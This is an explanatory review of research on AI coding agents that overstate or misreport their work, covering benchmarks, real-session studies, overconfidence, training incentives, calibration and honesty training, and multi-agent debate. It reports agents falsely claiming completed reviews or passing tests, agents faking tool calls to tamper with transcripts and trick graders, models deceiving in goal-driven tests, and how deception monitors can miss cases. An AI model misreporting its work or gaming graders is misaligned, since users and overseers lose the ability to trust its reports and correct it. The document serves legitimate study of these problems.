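The OverclaimBench percentages don't estimate how often agents make false claims in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with nested folders and defects spread across several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Consistent with this, a separate assay found that false completion was rare on small repositories. They also designed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. The prompt also asks about the scope of the review, so every run gives the agent an occasion to overstate it, whereas an agent that wasn't asked might not mention scope at all.

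A program counts the touched files without any judgment, but a language model classifies the reports. To test the model's consistency, the researchers had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs, and most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or merely didn't mention the gap. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The test doesn't show that the model interprets reports as a person would, since it could make the same mistake eight times.

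### False reports in everyday coding

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes it identified, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a test had passed or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't.

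The 22.58% corresponds to about 3,640 episodes of misreported work, which could have occurred in at most 18% of the sessions. But the method finds only what developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. A developer will notice that a button doesn't work, but has little reason to suspect that the agent skipped 46 of 221 files.

Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting accounts for a growing share of the episodes, even as objections overall become less frequent. Changes in how people use agents may explain more of this growth than changes in the agents. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 26.7% of episodes in command-line tools and 20.4% in code editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the period. The share also rose within each kind of tool, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

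Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took cases from this collection in which the user challenged a report and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 such claims with the records of the work and sorted them into four overlapping categories.

| What was wrong | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
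| The agent overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% | It reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch |
| It misreported an action, number or test result | 13.3% | It created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14 |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It presented a possible cause of missing sound as the established one |
| It attributed evidence to the wrong thing | 8.3% | It called a new version "healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one |

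Most of these agents had done real work. In the first example, the agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests successfully, but the changes never reached the place where the user needed them. In another case, an agent shortened the output of a code checker to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." The line shows that the checker ran, but it can also appear when the checker has found errors.

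Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions describe errors that came to light, so the low count doesn't show that invented actions are rare. Admitted cases overrepresent errors that a user can discover. A user who tries a feature finds out if the agent overstated what it does, but an agent's claim to have read a file can be false without anything visibly going wrong.

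Correcting the problem took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, with averages of 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than what the agent had said about it.

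To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also examined 435 work reports from a random sample of sessions, whether or not a user had objected. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully establish it, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. For example, if an agent tests only part of a server and then says the server will start normally, the claim is unfaithful even if the server does start. In the terms used for claims about files, that claim would be correct but not grounded.

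The researchers used the same sample to test FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the record of the work. Its instructions draw on the four categories. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Going by the published rates, 484 of the 2,356 claims in the comparison were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and wrongly flagged 42 other claims. When simply asked, the model caught 289 and wrongly flagged 78.

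One of the claims that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only if the user pressed a button. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a claim because the agent hadn't confirmed that a file existed after installation, although the standard installation command creates that file automatically.

The detector may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because Yang and colleagues concede that it may share errors with their annotations and with the step that matched its output to those annotations. The comparison also doesn't show whether the categories made the difference, since FaithDetector's instructions were more detailed in other ways too. But it caught 87% of unfaithful claims, which is a high share for a method that uses only the record, without running any code or waiting for a user to complain.

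### When agents admit that work is unfinished

An agent's final report may deserve more trust when the agent admits a failure than when it claims success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. They compared 61 final reports with what the coding agents had done, the files they had delivered and the test feedback they had received.

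Forty reports claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted nine of them. The other 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none. If contradictions were equally likely in both groups, all nine would fall among the completion claims less than 2% of the time. But 21 reports are too few to show that admissions are always accurate. Admissions are also harder to contradict, because "some tests still fail" is true of many more outcomes than "everything works".

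Several of the contradicted reports described a version other than the one delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program had produced the required output, but that version differed from every one it had run. GPT-5.5 described improvements from its fourth round of work, although the delivered version came from the third. These agents had seen relevant evidence, but it no longer applied, just as an answer about a configuration file can become outdated when someone edits the file. Qwen3.6 had less basis for its report, which called its web-research agent complete and validated one round after both test cases had scored 5 out of 100.

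Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it. They didn't penalize an agent if its product later failed on hidden test cases, as most did. New agents built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on those cases. Eleven of them had ended development with scores of at least 90 on the visible cases, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A completion claim that passes the audit can therefore accurately describe the agent's tests and still be poor evidence that the product works.

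### Predictions of success

When a model says it has finished a task, a user could ask how likely the work is to be correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 difficult programming tasks and three models that are now at least a generation old. A new instance of the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated its chance of success. The reviewer could read the code but couldn't run it.

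The table compares the average estimate with the share of solutions that worked. The AUROC columns show how well the estimates separated working solutions from failed ones when the model judged the task before any attempt, when it reviewed the solution, and when it reviewed the solution with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Solutions that worked | Average estimate after review | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after review | AUROC after a search for bugs |
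|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident by at least 34 percentage points, and seeing the solution didn't help them distinguish correct work from incorrect work. Their estimates before the attempt were slightly more informative, though the differences are too small to rule out chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model gave a task a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

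Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount for solutions that worked and solutions that failed. Platt scaling, the correction based on past results, reduced that model's error to 0.01 without a bug search. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed solutions, which suggests that the search found some real problems, but the sample is too small to be sure.

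The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But its estimates fell slightly more on tasks that later succeeded (by 46 points on average) than on those that failed (by 38). A developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have lost much of its successful work.

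Overconfidence of this kind isn't limited to one set of programming tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks with three ways of eliciting confidence. Predicted success was too high in every combination, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. The study also identifies a problem with multiplying an agent's confidence at each step to get a figure for the whole task. The product shrinks with every step, so it can appear to detect failure just because failed attempts tend to be longer. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses a probe instead of stated confidence to predict whether a task will succeed. The probe is trained on the model's activations at the moments when the model chooses an action.

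### Loose wording, carelessness or deception

An agent that falsely claims to have read every file may be using "read" loosely, summarising its work carelessly, or trying to make the user believe something it internally represents as false.

Loose wording explains some misleading reports. In OverclaimBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening only 21. GPT-5.6 Terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had left 85 unopened. The judge classified both reports as failing to mention a gap. A report counted as a false claim only if it stated that the agent had read files in full, so loose wording can't explain much of the 52.8%.

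Carelessness fits many of the cases from real coding sessions, where an agent did something useful and then claimed slightly too much for it. It also fits the *AgentSWE* reports that described an earlier or later version of the program. It is less convincing for the agent that opened one proof and claimed to have read 240. Random carelessness should also sometimes lead agents to report less than they did, but none of the 21 admissions in *AgentSWE* contained such an error. OverclaimBench can't test this, because it didn't judge the reports of agents that had touched every file. Still, one-sided errors don't require intent. If training rewards reports that sound complete, as Smyth and colleagues suspect, a model could learn to write them without tracking whether they are true.

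Some direct evidence shows that agents can falsify records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of those agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents were trying to game an evaluation, so the case is weak evidence about why an agent exaggerates what it did in an ordinary file review. It does show that a transcript is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

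For ordinary reviews, the fact that the record was in the agent's context doesn't prove deception, because models also overlook other text in long contexts. An admission after a challenge doesn't prove it either, because the agent may have checked the record for the first time only when challenged, or may just have agreed with the user.

A better test would be to copy the conversation as soon as the agent delivers its report and ask the copy to list the files it opened. If the list were accurate but the report claimed a complete review, carelessness would be a less plausible explanation for the false claim. Smyth and colleagues chose not to question agents afterwards, to avoid signalling that they were being tested, so their results don't show whether the agents could have given an accurate list.

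## How training rewards confident claims, and attempts to change that

Smyth and colleagues suspect that agents overclaim because training rewards reports that sound complete. School exams can create a similar incentive when a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank, because students then have no reason to leave a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models are scored this way, and that models optimised for such tests learn to guess. Of the ten benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model must repair software and earns credit only if the repair passes the software's tests.

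### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstention earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 1 it pays above 50%, with 3 above 75% and with 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for every question, so that a model can take it into account. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

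Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The newer o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 attempted 92% and o1 63%. o3 leads by 12 points on accuracy alone, but subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts o1 ahead, 31 to 26. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more right and wrong ones, but said that explaining this would take more research.

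OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions in a trivia set correctly and 26% wrongly, while its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

These comparisons show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that the scores caused the models to guess, because the models differ in many other ways. Testing for a causal effect would require training copies of the same model, one under each scoring rule.

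### When opening the file pays

Kalai and colleagues consider only answering and abstaining. An assistant that doesn't know what timeout `gunicorn.conf.py` sets can also open the file, which takes time. Let r be the chance of a right answer after opening the file, and k the cost of opening it, in points. Opening pays when

r − c(1 − r) − k > max(0, p − c(1 − p))

The left side is the expected score after opening the file, and the right side is the higher of the expected scores for abstaining and guessing. Suppose a guess of "30 seconds" has a 60% chance of being right, and an answer given after reading the file has a 98% chance.

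| Penalty for a wrong answer | Best choice without opening | Expected score | Expected score after opening, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guess | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Guess | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Abstain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 9 | Abstain | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Opening the file improves the expected score even without a penalty for wrong answers, as long as doing so takes few resources. A test that scores only correctness therefore can't by itself explain why an assistant would guess about a file it is unsure of. Guessing makes more sense when the model already seems likely to be right. If it has a 95% chance of being right and there is no penalty, opening the file adds at most 0.03 points, so even a mild limit on tool calls could outweigh the benefit. A penalty of 3 points raises that maximum to 0.12.

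Overconfidence makes this worse. If 60% of such files keep the default but the model acts as if 95% did, it will skip a check worth 0.38 points because the check appears to be worth only 0.03. Poor calibration can therefore lead to unopened files as well as wrong numbers.

### What a grader can't see

The scoring argument assumes that the grader has the right answer. For an open-ended report, a person or another model often reads the text and scores its quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models, which are trained to imitate raters' judgments, learn this preference too. Training against such a reward model would make a language model sound more confident without making it more accurate. The paper cites earlier work for the raters' preference.

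A grader who reads only the final report can't tell whether a model that claims to have read every file actually did. Suppose a false claim scores 0.1 points more than admitting that some files were left unread, but 1 point less if the grader catches it. Overclaiming then raises the model's expected score unless the grader catches more than about 9% of false claims. A grader who also read the transcript could exceed that rate much more easily.

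Training also tends to give one reward to a whole run. In their work on overconfident reasoning models, Wang and colleagues describe a common method, group relative policy optimization. It samples several responses to the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same value. If four runs earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the values are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the successful runs also contains a false "I read every file", the update reinforces that sentence along with the code that passed the tests.

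But this alone shouldn't make false claims more common. If they are just as frequent in failed runs, the positive and negative updates roughly cancel out. They become more common when they correlate with higher rewards, perhaps because the grader scores them highly, or because an agent that skips reading files has more time for the part of the task that the grader checks.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its work. According to the GPT-5 system card, models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. OpenAI adds that some deceptive behaviour may come from pretraining text. OpenAI trained o3 and can inspect its training runs, so its explanation deserves some weight, but the card doesn't describe an experiment that isolates the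 cause.

The evidence that later training can damage calibration is firmer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave to the options matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but worse after reinforcement learning. They also explain why pretraining should produce this match, at least roughly. If multiplying all the probabilities above some threshold by the same factor would improve the model's predictions of its training text, then training hasn't reached a minimum of the loss.

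A model can be well calibrated after pretraining and still make errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The contents of a private file are even harder, since they may not appear in the training text at all.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to make stated confidence part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

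reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90% gets −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% gets −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating p as the confidence gives the highest expected reward, which is p². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore has a higher expected reward.

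Not every scoring rule has this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn about −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training could teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table gives each result for HotpotQA first, then the average for six other question sets.

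| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness alone had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the same as its error rate. It would get that score by stating 100% confidence every time, and its AUROC of 0.50 is also consistent with that. Its calibration error on HotpotQA still improved because it answered more questions correctly. But on the other datasets, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 with almost no change in accuracy.

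The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other sets. Most of its benefit came from lowering confidence overall. Stating 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with the trained model's 0.21. The average calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21.

The same reward should also encourage a model to open files. In the Gunicorn example, a calibrated guess at 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and an answer after reading the file earns 0.96. Opening the file raises the average reward by up to 0.60, compared with 0.38 when only correctness counts. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is grounded. A model that remembers the answer to a HotpotQA question earns full credit even if both relevant paragraphs are missing.

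Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to use the Brier score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability q_i that the model gives to each possible confidence level i from 0 to N, and minimise

loss = Σ q_i (y − i/N)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to writing "90%" and 0.1 to writing "20%". The loss is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.73. Li and colleagues prove that the lowest expected loss comes from always stating the available number closest to the true chance of being right.

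They also trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. The last two columns show average calibration error on four other sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Other sets before | Other sets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

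The gains carried over to new questions but varied considerably. For Qwen, calibration error on a set of school maths problems stayed at 0.13. The largest errors after training were mostly on questions built around common misconceptions, where a wrong answer can seem especially plausible.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with the reward of Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The training adjusted the model's general level of confidence without making it better at telling which answers deserved less. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

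They attribute this to a common tendency among such models to almost never state low confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only when the model states it, so a model that almost never says "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% is right. In their analysis, the update for each level is proportional to the model's probability of stating it. The ConfTuner loss has a gradient of the same form, so it could also be slow to correct this tendency, even though it is computed over every level rather than only the one the model samples.

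Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones. Training then uses equal numbers of examples for every target. The model learns to state low confidence on its wrong answers but doesn't learn to imitate the reasoning behind them. They report better calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, at comparable accuracy. The method requires a separate round of training and 50 attempts per question.

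The AUROC in the HotpotQA experiment did rise, from 0.54 to 0.69. The missing paragraphs may explain the difference, since a model can detect a missing paragraph more easily than a wrong proof. If so, calibration training may work better for claims about unopened files than for mistakes in reasoning, because the model's context shows which files it opened.

### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training GPT-5 on tasks that it couldn't complete and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return errors, or removed an image or other important content from the request. The system card reports how often GPT-5-thinking and o3 gave deceptive responses in three related tests.

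| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions with the image removed | 87% | 9% |

The improvement is large, but the tests closely resemble the training tasks, and GPT-5-thinking differs from o3 in other ways besides this training. On a broader test of questions that a model should decline, the share declined rose only from 44% to 53%. That measure doesn't count needless refusals, so it doesn't show how many useful answers the training prevented.

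OpenAI also used a program to check the models' written reasoning for deception in a representative set of conversations. The program flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, 81% of its flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. This kind of monitor is best at finding cases where the reasoning conflicts with the answer, so it could miss an agent that claims to have read a file without considering whether it did.

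Tests by other researchers are less encouraging. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported a missing document but usually didn't report a missing download tool. It also gave mirages in Phantom-0. The comparison with OpenAI's figures may not be exact, because those figures apply to the version that reasons before answering. But the results suggest that a model can learn to report one obstacle and still fail to report a very similar one.

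GPT-5 did worse than o3 on one test in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, reporting a false value in 3% of runs, while o3 never did. With stronger instructions to pursue its goal, GPT-5 did so in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%. o3 was more deceptive on Apollo Research's other tests and on average. Training a model to admit that a tool is broken doesn't necessarily make it honest when a false report would serve a goal.

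Another approach rewards honesty separately. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its response. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses how well it followed them and notes any uncertainty. A reward model then scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. An agent could earn a reward for admitting that it had skipped 46 files, even if its main report didn't mention skipping them.

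The reward model has to distinguish true confessions from false ones. In the published description, it receives the request, the response and the confession. For a claim about reading files, it would also need the tool calls, because without them a false confession could look as convincing as a false report.

### Training for honesty

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also target honesty directly. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in five settings where models often said things they appeared to know were false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm, but answered the same questions correctly otherwise. In another, the researchers had trained a model to follow an encrypted instruction and deny doing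 so.

The most effective training data paired prompts that encouraged deception with honest responses. None of it came from the five settings, so the model had to apply a general habit to new cases. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also included a suitable request for honesty. The researchers chose settings that elicit dishonesty, so the 27% doesn't describe ordinary use. They kept only the harmful questions that Sonnet 3.7 answered wrongly, so its honesty on those started at zero.

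More than a third of the responses remained dishonest even with both measures. The method also addresses only part of the problem with files, because it teaches a model to say what it believes. An assistant that is sure the timeout is 30 seconds can say so honestly and be wrong. When an agent claims to have read all 240 proofs after opening one, honesty training might help if the model represents the claim as false, but it may do little if the model never checked its record of tool calls.

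### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of getting models to decline questions when the image is blank or wrong. Their method, TIDE, first trains the part of the model that connects images to text, so that the model can better tell which image belongs with a question. It then pairs each training question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer the question when the image is right and to explain the problem when it isn't.

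They used 3,000 questions for training and 1,000 others for the final test. Across ten models, some of which they trained several times, the share of blank and wrong images that produced mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. None of the remaining mirages involved blank images, and most involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's X-ray. A configuration file from another project would pose the same difficulty.

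The method also reduced mirages on a separate benchmark from 38.0% to 5.2% without further training, and the model's answer accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. Training models to refuse questions in general did not produce this effect. They had to be trained on the same question with both valid and invalid images.

The training also made models decline valid images. Four training runs of the same model, which differed only in their random starting point, declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of them. Suppose 1,000 users attach images and 20 attach the wrong one. Training that cuts the mirage rate from 65% to 10% prevents 11 mirages, but it also turns away 34 users with a valid image at the lower refusal rate, or 245 at the higher one. The training is then worthwhile only if a mirage does at least about 3 times as much harm as a needless refusal at the lower rate, or 22 times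 at the higher one. A radiologist might accept either ratio, but someone asking about holiday photos probably wouldn't.

Some of the measured errors may be disagreements about what counts as a wrong image. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image of the same kind, but on only 13 of 140 cases with a blank image.

### From closed questions to work with files

The experiments with calibration rewards used questions with short answers that a program could grade. An agent's report on a repository may contain dozens of claims, and most of them have no answer key. The agent also decides what to read, so its training should affect how it searches as well as how it reports what it finds. Lower calibration error on trivia is therefore weak evidence that an agent will notice which files it skipped.

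Results from 2026 are mixed. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview handled missing tools far better than Opus 4.6, although the gain may have causes other than honesty training. On OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely claimed a complete review in more than half of its incomplete runs, about a year after OpenAI introduced its remedy. That result can't show whether the remedy helped without a comparison to a version of the model trained without it.

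New problems can also appear while old ones improve. When OpenAI repeated its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it added tests for two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. Tests built around known failures have to be updated as models find other ways to satisfy a grader.

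Claims about reading files may be easier to train than most other claims in a report, because they can be checked against the agent's tool calls. After a review, a developer could ask the agent how likely it is that it opened each file, compare the answers with the log and use the Brier score as a reward. The program that counts touched files in OverclaimBench already makes this kind of comparison. But under its lenient rule, an agent could earn a perfect score by opening one line of every file and truthfully reporting that it had opened them all. The reward would have to cover which lines the agent read, and the developer would still need a separate test of whether the review caught planted defects.

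## When models disagree with each other or with the user

Suppose a user asks two assistants what timeout `gunicorn.conf.py` sets. One answers 30 seconds with 95% confidence, and the other answers 60 seconds with 90% confidence. The file can't set both, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 185%, so at least one assistant is overconfident about this file.

Either assistant may still be well calibrated overall. If 95% of the first assistant's claims at that confidence are right, a second assistant will tend to disagree with it on the 5% that are wrong. But together they must be overconfident on the claims they dispute, because in 100 disputes like this one they would make 200 claims with an average confidence of 92.5%, and at most 100 could be right.

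Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, give a formula for combining two conflicting answers. If both confidences are calibrated, the errors are independent and exactly one answer is right, the chance that it is the first one is

c₁(1 − c₂) / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two assistants' confidences. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, the result is 0.095 / 0.140, or about 68%. It falls to about 66% if both assistants could be wrong. A user who hears both answers should therefore be much less sure of "30 seconds" than the first assistant is.

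Further discussion between the assistants helps only if it brings in new evidence or exposes a mistake. If neither has opened the file, arguing about typical timeouts won't show them what this project uses. If one has read the configuration file and the other the start script, both may be right about what they read, and telling each other which file they used would quickly explain the conflict.

### How debate changes confidence

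*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how models' confidence changes as they argue. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions, and each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. The researchers then ran three variations in which models debated copies of themselves. The table shows the average stated chance of winning.

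| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, with each side's estimates shown to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Two copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the average stated chance of winning should be 50% in every cell. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with a stated chance above 75%. Models became more confident as they argued even when they were told that each side had a 50% chance.

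Each model gave its estimate before it saw the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This may explain some of the overconfidence, but it doesn't easily explain the increase, since the imbalance was there from the first round.

Winning a policy debate is different from being right about a file, because the winner depends on how a judge weighs the arguments, and the models had to defend whichever side they were given. A skilled debater can have good reason to expect to win with a false claim. The experiment shows that models can become more confident through argument alone, but it doesn't show how often they would be wrong about a timeout. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

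Debate worked better in a test where both models had all the evidence. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) used 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, each of which included the relationships and probabilities needed to answer it. Qwen3-32B or a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered first, and the other model checked the answer. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more replies.

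In one example, talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and the two are negatively correlated among admitted students. DeepSeek-R1 answered that talent affects effort. Qwen3 pointed out that looking only at admitted students creates the correlation, because a less talented student needs more effort to be admitted. DeepSeek-R1 then corrected its answer.

Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. That count leaves out correct answers that debate made wrong, but debate corrected far more answers than it spoiled. High confidence was also common in this test, because the first model was prompted to be more self-confident and neither model's stated confidence ever fell below 60%.

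Confidence rose in these debates too. A model often became more confident after changing its answer, and didn't become less confident when it defended its answer. Both models were also more likely to concede to a more confident opponent, which is dangerous if the opponent is wrong.

A dispute about a timeout resembles this test if both assistants have the relevant line in their context and one has misread it. If neither has opened the file, the dispute is closer to a policy debate, and the more confident assistant may win without better evidence.

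Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 debate factual questions. When only one model began with the right answer, fewer than half of the debates ended with both agreeing on it.

Results improved when the models also exchanged confidence scores that the researchers had calibrated on other questions. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.3% to 83.3% on exam questions. But on difficult calculations, Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, better than any version of its debates with GPT-4o-mini, so a weaker partner can make the final answer worse even when both models share their confidence.

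### What agreement is worth

If both assistants say "30 seconds", that answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Take yes-or-no claims, such as "nothing in this project overrides the timeout", and two models that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. They agree in 58% of cases, and 84.5% of those shared answers are right. If the models tend to be right and wrong on the same claims, they agree more often, but the agreement means less. For models with accuracy p and a correlation of ρ between their correctness, the chance that a shared answer is right is

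[p² + ρp(1 − p)] / [p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)]

| Correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Shared answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 9.0% | 84.5% |
| 0.21 | 53.4% | 13.4% | 79.9% |
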